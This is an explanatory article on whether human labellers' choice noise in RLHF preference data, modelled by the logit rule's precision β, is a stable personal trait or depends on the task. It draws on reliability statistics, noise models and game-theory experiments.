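# Is a Human Labeller's Choice Noise a Stable Trait or a Product of the Task?

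## What choice noise is and how labelling models measure it

Choice noise is a person's tendency to choose differently when the same choice comes up again, or to choose the option they value less. Psychologists have modelled it mathematically since the 1920s, and economists use much the same models to study how people buy things and play games. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots and other systems partly on human choices. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare two outputs of a system and pick the better one.

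Labellers are not equally careful, so some researchers estimate a score for how reliably each one picks the higher-value option. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, uses such scores to give some labellers more influence than others. But each score comes from one batch of comparisons, done on one day or over a few weeks. It is more likely to hold for the next batch if choice noise is a lasting trait of the labeller than if the task produces it.

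### From comparisons to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the procedure with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. A developer collects thousands of such choices and fits a reward model to them, which is a function that scores any answer to any prompt. In practice, the developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the network until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developer then trains the chatbot further to favour answers that score well.

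Labellers don't supply the rewards themselves. The developer estimates them by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. This requires a rule that turns two rewards into a probability of choice, and the rule has to allow for mistakes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that without this allowance, every choice requires the chosen option's reward to be at least as high as the rejected one's. A labeller who picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday would then force the two rewards to be equal, and a single careless click could rule out the correct ranking.

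A labeller's mistakes can also show how close two options are in value. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical teachers (its word for labellers) who compare A with B, where A is worth slightly more. One is perfectly rational and always picks A, so the learner finds out that A is better but not by how much. The other sometimes confuses options of similar value and occasionally picks B, which lets the learner infer that the gap is small.

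### The logit choice rule

Most of this work uses the logit choice rule, which gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × value gap)).

The value gap is how much more the labeller values one option than the other. The precision, β, sets how strongly choices follow that gap; papers on reward learning usually call it the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the labeller picks at random, and as β grows the chance of picking the better option approaches 100%, which is why *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β as a measure of the annotator's ability. With a value gap of 1, the labeller has a 57% chance of choosing the better option at β = 0.3, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

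| Precision (β) | Picks the better option, gap of 1 | Gives the same answer twice, gap of 1 | Picks the better option, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 51% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 99.8% |

The figures for repeated answers assume that the labeller does not remember the first answer. Even at β = 1, nearly four in ten repeat answers would contradict the first. But the unit of value is arbitrary, and only the product of β and the value gap can be estimated from choices, not either one separately (the scale confound).

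*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out a simple account of perception that leads to the formula. Each option has a value, a random error disturbs how the labeller perceives it, and the labeller picks whichever option then looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities take exactly the logit form, and a larger β means that values are large relative to the errors. Jeon and colleagues reach the same formula by describing a person who settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best. They show that the logit rule is the description that assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin means a lower β.

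The assumed β also determines how much a learner concludes from one answer. Suppose the learner is unsure whether A is better by 1 or B is better by 1, and the labeller picks A. The odds that A is better then rise by a factor of exp(β), which is 1.35 at β = 0.3 but about 20 at β = 3. A learner who assumes β = 3 for a labeller whose true β is 0.3 treats a nearly random choice as strong evidence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulations that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. They also proved that when a person picks a worse option, the likelihood of the true rewards shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

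Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. The formula they fitted had no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 for everyone. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, nobody picks the better option more than 95% of the time, no matter how much better it is.

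Researchers usually fix β at 1 or some other constant. Ghosal and colleagues described this as the usual practice in 2022, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still call it typical. In early 2023, Barnett and colleagues instead gave each teacher a separate β and showed that a less precise teacher is often the more informative one to ask. Later that year, *Active teacher selection for reward learning* added a procedure for estimating each teacher's β from data. The algorithm from Barnett and colleagues, though, is given every β in advance and keeps each teacher's β the same for every question. It therefore assumes that β is stable, and its choice of whom to ask depends on that assumption.

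### Noise, disagreement and bias

A labeller can look unreliable without being noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a long, detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. Each user might give the same verdict every time they were asked. They would then disagree because their values differ, and neither would show any choice noise. Their answers would still look erratic in a pooled dataset, because no single set of rewards predicts both.

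Agreement rates between labellers cannot show whether they disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different values. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening. That could happen if they all had identical values and each picked the better answer 84% of the time, or if they never made mistakes but wanted different things in 27% of cases. Distinguishing these explanations requires asking the same person the same question again. Researchers without repeated questions have to assume an explanation, and their assumptions differ. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives each annotator a personal set of values and keeps β at 1 for everyone, so it attributes differences between people to their values. The 2023 work on teachers, which Freedman co-authored, gives everyone the same values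 and attributes the differences to β.

Steady bias is different because it can persist when a person repeats a judgement. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who makes this error once may well make it again, and would then score highly on a consistency check. Horter's group propose lowering β for individual comparisons in which another language model detects a likely bias, which makes β a property of the answer rather than the person.

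Estimates of β can reflect bias as well as noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with known biases demonstrating how to cross a grid, then fitted β as though their errors were random. The fitted β stayed nearly the same across goals for short-sighted people, but varied more for people who were too optimistic about good outcomes. So if a labeller's β partly reflects bias, whether it carries over to another task may depend on the kind of bias.

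### The trait and task hypotheses

Under the trait hypothesis, some labellers are consistently more precise than others across sessions and tasks, so a labeller's precision score in one predicts their score in another. Under the task hypothesis, precision depends on the task, such as how hard the comparison is or how awkward the controls are, and labellers' ranking on one batch does not predict their ranking on the next.

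The task very likely affects choice noise to some degree. In a user study, Ghosal and colleagues had seven people express the same goals both by comparing paths across a grid and by steering through it with deliberately slippery controls. The comparisons were close to perfect, and fitting a β improved on the default of 1 only for the steering. But choice noise could still be a trait if the task affects everyone's precision equally. If steering halves everyone's precision, the most precise person at comparing is still the most precise at steering. A change in how people rank from one task to the other would count against the trait hypothesis.

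Between the two hypotheses lies a mixed one, in which some of a person's precision is general and some belongs to that person on that kind of task. Statisticians call the task-specific part a person-by-task interaction. Written as a sum, with logarithms because β acts as a multiplier:

log β = overall average + person + task + person-by-task interaction + session and measurement error.

If choice noise is purely a trait, the person term contains all the lasting differences between people, whereas under the pure task hypothesis that term is zero. An economist who labels answers about economics consistently but answers about jazz carelessly has a large interaction term.

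Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out almost the same possibilities as three nested models, with a single β for everyone, one β per teacher across all subjects, or one for each combination of teacher and subject. They apply the third, most general model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, after sorting the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. These estimates cannot be used to determine whether choice noise is a trait or a product of the task. To get a unique fit, they set β to 1 for every group on one reference topic, which assumes that all groups are equally precise on that topic. They also hold each β fixed over time, though they acknowledge that real teachers may change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also takes a mixed view, concluding from labelling data that inconsistency arises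 from particular annotators in particular domains.

### Testing whether a score lasts

The most basic test is to have the same people do the same task again. Test-retest reliability is how well the second measurement reproduces the differences between people found in the first. If it is low, most of the original differences came from measurement error or temporary states, and little of them would carry over to another task or occasion.

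A cross-task test measures the same people on a different task. If their scores are stable on a retest but don't predict their scores on the other task, the person-by-task interaction is large. The retest has to come first, because unreliable scores limit how strongly the two tasks can correlate. If scores on each task have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfectly general trait would produce a correlation of only 0.5 between them.

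Testing whether choice noise is stable over time requires repeating the same task days or months later. Kaufmann and colleagues name fatigue as a possible cause of changes in β but leave its effect open. Practice could have the opposite effect. People's values can also drift between sessions, and the resulting changes in their answers look like noise. A study that changes both the task and the day cannot show which one changed the scores.

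The usual measure in such studies is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in a score that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + other variance).

The table below gives invented β scores for five labellers in a first session, followed by three possible outcomes of a second session.

| Labeller | First session | Retest A | Retest B | Retest C |
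|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Chloe | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Dev | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Eva | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| ICC, agreement | | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| ICC, consistency | | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In retest A, labellers keep almost exactly the same places. In retest B, a labeller's first score is useless for predicting the second, but the group average is unchanged, so comparing only averages would make precision look stable. In retest C, everyone has gained 0.6, perhaps through practice. The agreement version of the ICC counts that shared gain as error, while the consistency version ignores it. Consistency is enough for a developer who only wants to rank labellers, but one who puts the old β back into the logit rule needs agreement, because Ana's precision has more than doubled.

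An ordinary correlation would also be 1.0 in retest C. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* rejects ordinary correlations for this purpose because they miss such systematic shifts. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend computing the different versions together and treating a consistency figure higher than the agreement figure as a sign of a shift.

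*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses a common convention from the methodologists Koo and Li: an ICC below 0.5 is poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. Studies do not always calculate the ICC in the same way. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus on which formula suits a retest. It also discusses guidance from the US drug regulator that lists the time between measurements as a key consideration. An ICC of 0.7 after ten minutes is much weaker evidence of a trait than the same ICC after six months.

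## Theory: what a noise estimate can and cannot separate

A labeller with β = 3 who sees a value gap of 1 picks the better option 95% of the time. So does a labeller with β = 1 who sees a gap of 3, because the logit rule depends only on β multiplied by the gap. If the second labeller always sees gaps three times as large, the two have the same choice probabilities on every pair, and more comparisons can't distinguish them. Repeating the same comparisons doesn't help, since on the pair above both would give the same answer twice about 91% of the time.

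### Strong opinions look like precision

Suppose two people compare answers to medical questions. A nurse thinks a missing warning ruins an answer but reads in a hurry, while a retired teacher considers it a minor flaw but reads carefully. Both might choose the answer with the warning 95% of the time. A developer who assumes they share the same values and differ only in β will estimate the same β for both, and so overestimate how carefully the nurse reads.

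Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved a version of this for reward models that give each answer both an average reward and its own amount of noise. Multiplying all the averages and noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Ordinary reward models avoid the problem by fixing the amount of noise, but then extra disagreement between labellers shows up as a smaller difference in reward. If β instead follows a formula with unknown coefficients, it still can't be distinguished from the reward difference unless part of that formula is fixed in advance, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025).

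Games have the same ambiguity. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game can behave exactly like a very irrational one in a high-stakes game. In the extreme case, a person chooses every option equally often. That looks like β = 0, but *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) treats it as perfectly rational, because someone indifferent between the options might choose that way.

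The confound is harmless to a developer who only wants to predict the same labeller's answers to similar pairs, because those predictions depend only on the product of β and the gap. It matters for reliability weighting, which gives labellers with high estimates more influence. If a high estimate reflects strong opinions, the developer is giving labellers more influence for feeling strongly rather than for being careful. The confound also matters when a learner has to estimate the size of a gap. Barnett and colleagues proved that their learner's estimates converge on the true values as it asks more random questions, but their learner is given each teacher's β from the start.

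### What breaks the tie

To separate β from the value gap, a researcher needs information about the size of the gap that doesn't come from the choices. One option is to tell people what to value. Ghosal and colleagues did this with a known calibration reward, so they could calculate the gaps and estimate β directly. The method assumes that people fully adopt the assigned goal, and that they are as noisy in pursuing it as they are in judging by their own values. The second assumption is doubtful for labelling, because applying someone else's scoring rule to coloured squares is a different task from deciding which of two poems is better.

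Money can also set the scale. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, consider a planner who needs to learn people's private costs, such as a grid operator who pays households to shift their electricity use. In an extension of their method, the planner offers a choice between two identical arrangements with different payments. Everything except the payment cancels out, so the chance of taking the larger payment is

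P(larger payment) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payment difference)).

Someone who takes an extra euro 73% of the time has a β of 1 per euro. The planner can then recover the costs by dividing the estimates from that person's other choices by β. The bound on the error in those costs grows in proportion to 1/β, so noisier people have to answer more questions for the same guarantee.

This assumes that a euro is worth the same to everyone. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that a researcher can fix the coefficient on cost at −1 and estimate the scale instead, but the estimated scale then reflects sensitivity to cost. That sensitivity can vary with income, so a poorer person who cares more about each euro would score as more precise in euros than a richer person who is equally careful.

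Hess's algebra gives a partial check on whether people differ in overall scale or only in their sensitivity to cost. Someone who is only more sensitive to cost than others will pay less to shorten a journey by ten minutes. Someone who responds more strongly to cost, time and everything else in the same proportion will pay the same amount as others. The second pattern is a pure difference of scale, but it could come from either less noise or stronger preferences overall. Using choices about money to measure a labeller's noise also assumes that noise carries over between tasks, which is the question at issue. Almost everyone who judges essays erratically can still see that six euros is more than five.

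Fang and colleagues use a shared value scale. Besides the comparisons, each answer gets two labels recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. If the noise is normally distributed, the average reward is at the high threshold, 1, and the low threshold is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 2. If the answer had passed the low threshold 98% of the time, the average would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

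This works only if the thresholds mean the same thing throughout. Fang and colleagues took theirs from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, which gave everyone a common scale by construction, but human raters may not share one. *PEBS* (2026) observes that some people stretch a 0–100 scale, others compress it, and some start from a different baseline, and it proposes a correction for individual raters. A labeller who places the two thresholds twice as far apart as the developer assumes will look half as noisy.

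Virk and colleagues calculated that, in games, if the researcher assumes the rewards are twice their true size, the estimated noise doubles and β is halved, while the relative importance of the different rewards stays correct. The ranking of labellers would not change if the same scaling error applied to everyone. But an error that differed from person to person could mislead a study of traits, because it would look like a lasting difference in precision.

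### How a flexible noise model can fit anything

In laboratory games the researcher sets the payoffs, which seems to solve the problem of scale but leaves open what kind of errors people make. Economists often model such games with quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every player follows a noisy choice rule and takes account of the others' noise. Random errors cause the noise, as in the account of perception behind the logit rule, but here they disturb the expected payoff of each action. In equilibrium, players correctly predict how often these errors lead the others to choose each action.

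Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that QRE can fit any play in a single game if players use every action at least occasionally and the researcher does not specify the distribution of the errors. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

Their proof for two actions can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose B is worth 1 more than A, yet a player picks A 90% of the time. Suppose also that B has no error, while A's error is +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. In nine plays out of ten, A then looks better by 0.5 and the player takes it. The model fits these choices perfectly, although the player nearly always picks the worse action.

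This is still possible when the two errors must have identical distributions but can depend on each other. Suppose B's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6, and A's error is B's error plus 1.2, with any value above 6 wrapping round to continue from −6. Both errors are then uniform over the same range, and A still wins 90% of the time. Haile and colleagues note that the theorem also covers a single person choosing alone, so it applies to labellers.

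The logit rule is stricter because it requires independent and identically distributed errors, and for any β above 0 the better option is more likely to be chosen. But it can still be too easy to satisfy. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-action game in which, once β is high enough, the logit version predicts that players almost never use one of the actions. It then allows nearly any split between the other two, as long as players choose the better one at least as often. For a labeller who answers a single pair many times, any frequency from 50% up to just below 100% corresponds to some β. Testing the rule properly requires a second pair with a different known gap. If the labeller is right 73% of the time at a gap of 1, the logit rule predicts 88% at a gap of 2.

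Haile and colleagues therefore recommend comparing behaviour across games, assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change. Under this assumption, for example, players should choose an action more often if only that action becomes more valuable. They concede that it may be too strong an assumption if errors depend on the stakes.

*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) developed this approach into a formal test. It showed that a series of games with varying payoffs can reveal how players value money and how their errors are distributed, provided that neither changes between games. The researchers ran an experiment with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They strongly rejected the logit rule, because small errors and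 extremely large ones were more common than it predicts and moderate ones were rarer. Participants also tended to choose the action at the top of the screen by mistake. With flexible assumptions about money and errors, however, the researchers could not reject noisy best response for 70% of the participants.

Testing whether precision is a trait involves circular assumptions. Researchers test the shape of the noise by assuming that the noise stays the same from game to game, and they test whether it stays the same by assuming a shape, usually the logit. If a player's estimated β differs between two games, the player's precision may have changed, or the logit rule may describe the errors badly in at least one of the games.

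### Noisy responses, noisy values and random answers

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates models of choice by where randomness enters one person's answers. A person may have fixed values and make random errors when comparing the options, or the values themselves may fluctuate. The difference affects what β measures.

Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call these response noise and preference noise. They simulate a person choosing between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The person is usually slightly averse to risk, and so usually prefers the $5, but their attitude to risk varies around that level and their response has ordinary logit noise. This person takes the gamble 53% of the time. When they are feeling bold, the gamble can look better by as much as 3 units of value, but when they are feeling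 cautious, the $5 never looks better by more than 0.7. Under the logit rule, a larger gap in value makes the better-looking option more likely to be chosen, so boldness raises the rate of gambling more than caution lowers it.

Bhatia and Loomes then simulated people with both kinds of noise and fitted a model that had only response noise. The estimates were biased, making risk-neutral people appear averse to risk and very risk-averse people appear less so than they were. A model with only preference noise wrongly implies that nobody ever picks an option that is worse in every respect. A model with only response noise predicts such choices far more often than they happen.

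In labelling, the mix of pairs in a batch therefore affects the estimated β. A labeller whose values fluctuate may waver between a warm answer and a concise one, but will reliably choose an answer that is both warmer and more concise than the other. The same labeller would get a low β on a batch full of trade-offs and a high β on a batch where one answer in each pair is better in every way.

Standard models that give everyone the same amount of response noise can also imply that a more risk-averse person takes the riskier option more often. The economists Apesteguia and Ballester raised the problem of this reversal in 2018, and *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) takes it up. In these models, strong risk aversion shrinks the value gap between the options, so the same noise pushes choices closer to 50%. This is another case of the scale confound, because a difference in taste looks like a difference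 in precision. Letting each person's attitude to risk vary at random removes the reversals in choices between two options.

Some errors don't depend on the options' values, like the one answer in ten that Christiano and colleagues assumed to be random. The review *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes these lapses, or trembles, from noise in people's estimates of the options, which makes answers more variable when the options are similar. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* explains that lapses are easiest to detect from mistakes on easy trials, and that ignoring them may bias the estimated slope, which plays the role of β in experiments on perception.

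This bias can reverse the order of two labellers' estimated β even when both labellers are stable. Suppose Ines has a β of 3 but answers one question in ten at random, while Jonas has a β of 1.5 and never lapses. A developer fits the plain logit rule separately to a batch of hard pairs and a batch of easy pairs.

| Labeller | Correct, gap of 1 | Fitted β, gap of 1 | Correct, gap of 3 | Fitted β, gap of 3 |
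|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (β = 3, 10% random) | 91% | 2.3 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Jonas (β = 1.5, no lapses) | 82% | 1.5 | 99% | 1.5 |

Ines looks more precise on the hard batch and less precise on the easy one, though neither labeller has changed. Comparing the two batches would show a person-by-task interaction that comes entirely from the wrong noise model. Adding a lapse rate for each labeller would remove the interaction, but estimating that rate requires enough easy pairs to detect the lapses.

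### Shared and personal effects of the task

Even with the right noise model, a labeller's β may change from task to task, and only some of those changes matter for weighting. An estimate of log β is still the sum of an overall average and person, task and interaction terms, but it now needs separate terms for the session effect (the labeller's good or bad day) and the sampling error from a limited number of comparisons. Because of the scale confound, the person term reflects more than care, since a labeller who sees every gap as k times larger adds log k to it. If the labeller has strong opinions only about economics, the increase goes into the interaction term instead.

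A task effect multiplies everyone's β by the same factor, so it cancels out of any comparison between labellers. The table shows three invented labellers, weighted in proportion to β because that is how evidence from independent votes on the same pair adds up under the logit rule. The second task halves everyone's precision. The last column adds an interaction that multiplies Farid's β by 4 and divides Hugo's by 4.

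| Labeller | First task: β (weight) | Second task, shared effect only | Second task, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 0.5 (14%) | 0.25 (14%) | 1 (57%) |
| Grace | 1 (29%) | 0.5 (29%) | 0.5 (29%) |
| Hugo | 2 (57%) | 1 (57%) | 0.25 (14%) |

If there is only the shared effect, a developer can keep the old weights. Each vote now provides half as much evidence, so the developer should draw weaker conclusions overall, but Hugo should still have four times Farid's influence. If the interaction is present, the old weights give the most influence to the least precise labeller.

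### How many comparisons a score needs

Even if nothing about a labeller changes, two batches will give different estimates of β by chance. The size of this error follows from how much one comparison reveals. The formula that Liu and colleagues give for the information in a comparison reduces, for a single β and a known gap, to

information = p × (1 − p) × gap²,

where p is the chance of picking the better option. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. At β = 1 and a gap of 1, p is 0.731 and each comparison contributes 0.197. Fifty comparisons contribute 9.8, which gives a standard error of 0.32. Two hundred give 0.16, since halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

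A standard error of 0.32 is large next to a β of 1. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. If another labeller has a true β of 1.5, the labeller with the lower true β will get the higher estimate about 15% of the time after 50 comparisons each, and about 2% of the time after 200 each.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the choice of pairs. At a gap of 0.2, a labeller with β = 1 is right only 55% of the time, and the standard error after 50 comparisons is 1.4, so the estimate of β is almost useless. The best gap for estimating this labeller's β is about 2.4, where the standard error falls to 0.21. Very easy pairs are also uninformative. At a gap of 6, the labeller has an 88% chance of making no mistakes in 50 comparisons, in which case the best-fitting β is infinite. These figures assume the gap is known. In practice the developer estimates it too, which makes the errors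 larger.

Sampling error limits how well one score can predict another. Suppose the average β is around 1 and each labeller answers 50 comparisons per session. Sampling error then adds about 0.32², or 0.10, to the variance of log β. If the person, interaction and session terms also have a variance of 0.10 each, the total variance is 0.40, and the correlation between two scores is the variance they share divided by that total.

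| Where the second score comes from | Terms it shares with the first | Correlation, 50 comparisons | Correlation, 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same session | Person, interaction, session | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Same task, another day | Person, interaction | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Another task, same session | Person, session | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Another task, another day | Person | 0.25 | 0.31 |

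A retest on the same task counts the labeller-by-task interaction as a lasting difference between people, so it overstates how well the score will carry over to other work. Testing two tasks in one sitting also overstates this, because a tired labeller may do badly on both. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the sampling error. In this example, even with unlimited comparisons, the correlation between different tasks on different days would be no more than 0.33.

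### How far to trust a first score

A developer who has a labeller's score from one batch could use it unchanged for the next batch, ignore it and assume that the labeller is average, or choose something in between. The best choice depends on the correlation between the scores. Put both scores in standard form, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call their correlation r. On a retest, r is the reliability of the score. If the developer predicts the second score by multiplying the first by some number b, the expected squared error is

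1 − 2br + b².

Using the raw first score (b = 1) gives an error of 2(1 − r), and using the group average (b = 0) gives an error of 1. The error is smallest at b = r, where it equals 1 − r². Setting b = r is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the group average in proportion to its unreliability.

| Correlation (r) | Raw first score | Group average | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
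| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Raw scores are more accurate than the group average only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.5, the two are equally accurate, and optimal shrinkage has a quarter less error than either. At r = 0.25, the raw score has 50% more error than the group average, and even optimal shrinkage has only 6% less.

With the variances above, a labeller who scores two standard deviations above an average β of 1 has an estimated β of 3.5. At a gap of 1, the logit rule predicts 97% correct answers from that estimate. If the next batch is a different task on another day, r is 0.25 and the shrunken estimate is about 1.4, which predicts 80%.

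Shrinkage needs a value for r, and developers often have only one batch from which to estimate it. *PEBS* uses empirical Bayes shrinkage, which sets the amount of shrinkage from the data, and applies it to the way each rater uses the scoring scale. The same method could correct β for sampling error within a single batch, but it could not identify which differences came from that day or that task. In the example, the estimate of r from one batch would be 0.75. A developer who used that value to shrink the estimates before moving to another task on another day would have an expected error of 1.19, which is higher than the error from treating all the labellers as equally precise.

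## Game experiments: how precision changes from game to game

Experimental games are well suited to testing how a change of task affects precision, because the researcher sets the payoffs and can change one at a time while drawing players from the same pool. Economists usually write precision as λ or η instead of β, but it plays the same role in the logit rule.

### Quantal response equilibrium in one game

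In an uneven version of matching pennies, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right, neither seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs in units of ten cents, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both players were perfectly rational, neither could settle on one action, because the other would exploit it. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the column player chooses Left 10% of the time, so Up and Down are each worth 0.9 to the row player. The row player chooses Up half the time, which makes Left and Right equally good for the column player. Oddly, the size of the payoff of 9 doesn't affect how often the row player chooses Up.

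Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) replaces perfect choice with the logit rule. If p is the chance of Up and q the chance of Left, Up is worth 9q to the row player and Down is worth 1 − q. Left is worth 1 − p to the column player and Right is worth p. The equilibrium is the pair of rates that satisfies both of these equations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

Suppose λ is 1. If the column player chose Left half the time, Up would have an advantage of 4 and the row player would choose it 98% of the time. A column player who expects this chooses Left only 28% of the time, which cuts the advantage of Up to about 1.8 and the rate at which the row player chooses it to 85%. If these steps are repeated, the rates settle at 89% for Up and 31% for Left.

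| λ | Chooses Up | Chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 5.38 | 69% | 11% |
| Infinite | 50% | 10% |

The rate at which a player chooses Up rises and then falls as precision (λ) grows. A rate near 50% can therefore come from very noisy or very precise play, so a researcher has to fit both players' rates together.

### Four games and four values of λ

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) used this game and three variants to study how the size of the payoffs and differences between players affect behaviour. The players were 96 Caltech students, in sessions of 12. Each session played two of the four games for 50 rounds each, with new random pairs every round. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) lists the session results for each game, and the choice rates below are averages of those results.

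| Game | Payoffs | Estimated λ | Chose Up | Chose Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | As above | 5.38 | 64% | 23% |
| B | Column player's payoffs multiplied by 4 | 0.75 | 63% | 24% |
| C | Both players' payoffs multiplied by 4 | 1.97 | 59% | 26% |
| D | Row player's 9 reduced to 4 | 7.33 | 55% | 33% |

McKelvey and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that a single value of λ fits all four games. The highest estimate of λ is almost ten times the lowest, which looks like strong evidence that the game determines precision.

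But part of the difference comes from the units. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives the rule that multiplying every payoff by s divides the fitted λ by s if behaviour stays the same. Game C is Game A with every payoff quadrupled. If students had a fixed λ, it would be 5.38 in both games, and their choices in Game C would follow relative payoffs four times as closely. If they responded only to relative payoffs, they would play the two games identically, and λ in Game C would be 5.38/4 = 1.35. The estimate of 1.97 is much nearer to 1.35. Relative to the stakes, precision was 46% higher in Game C than in Game A.

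Game B is an even clearer case, because its λ is only a seventh of Game A's although the choice rates are almost the same. Fitting QRE to Game A's choice rates with Game B's payoffs gives a λ of about 0.9, so most of the drop to 0.75 would have appeared even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The column players had four times as much to gain from choosing well but barely responded, and QRE can represent that only as extra noise.

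The high estimate for Game D is much less certain. Only two sessions used this game, and the row players chose Up 46% of the time in one and 64% in the other. Any λ from about 5 to 10 fits the average choice rates nearly as well as 7.33, so there is little reason to think that players in Game D were more precise than those in Game A.

The experiment therefore rules out a fixed precision for each cent of payoff, but it is much weaker evidence that these games differ in how hard they are to play well. If labellers similarly judge gaps in quality relative to the other pairs in a batch, their β per unit of reward would fall whenever a developer gave them a batch with larger gaps, even if their choices became no more erratic.

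### Risk aversion, learning and the method of fitting

The fitted values of λ also describe the choices poorly. In Game A, a λ of 5.38 predicts that column players choose Left 11% of the time, but they chose it 23% of the time. Goeree and colleagues argue that the mistake is in the assumed values, because risk-averse people don't value 90 cents nine times as much as 10 cents. They modelled the value of an amount of money x as x^(1−r), where a higher r means more aversion to risk, and estimated r at 0.43 for the four games. Ninety cents is then worth only about 3.5 times as much as ten. With these values, the row player in Game A is indifferent when the column player chooses Left 22% of the time instead of 10%, and 22% is close to the observed rate. In Game D the required rate rises from 20% to 31%, and the observed rate was 33%.

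With risk aversion included, a single noise level fits all four games better than four separate λs without it. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit in which higher is better, is −5,929 for this two-parameter model, compared with −6,185 for the four-parameter model and −6,654 for a model in which everyone chooses at random. Much of the apparent change in precision between these games could therefore come from a wrong assumption about value, as expected from the scale confound.

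Goeree's group also fitted the model to a game of their own and to three games from an experiment by Jack Ochs. They report noise as μ, or 1/λ.

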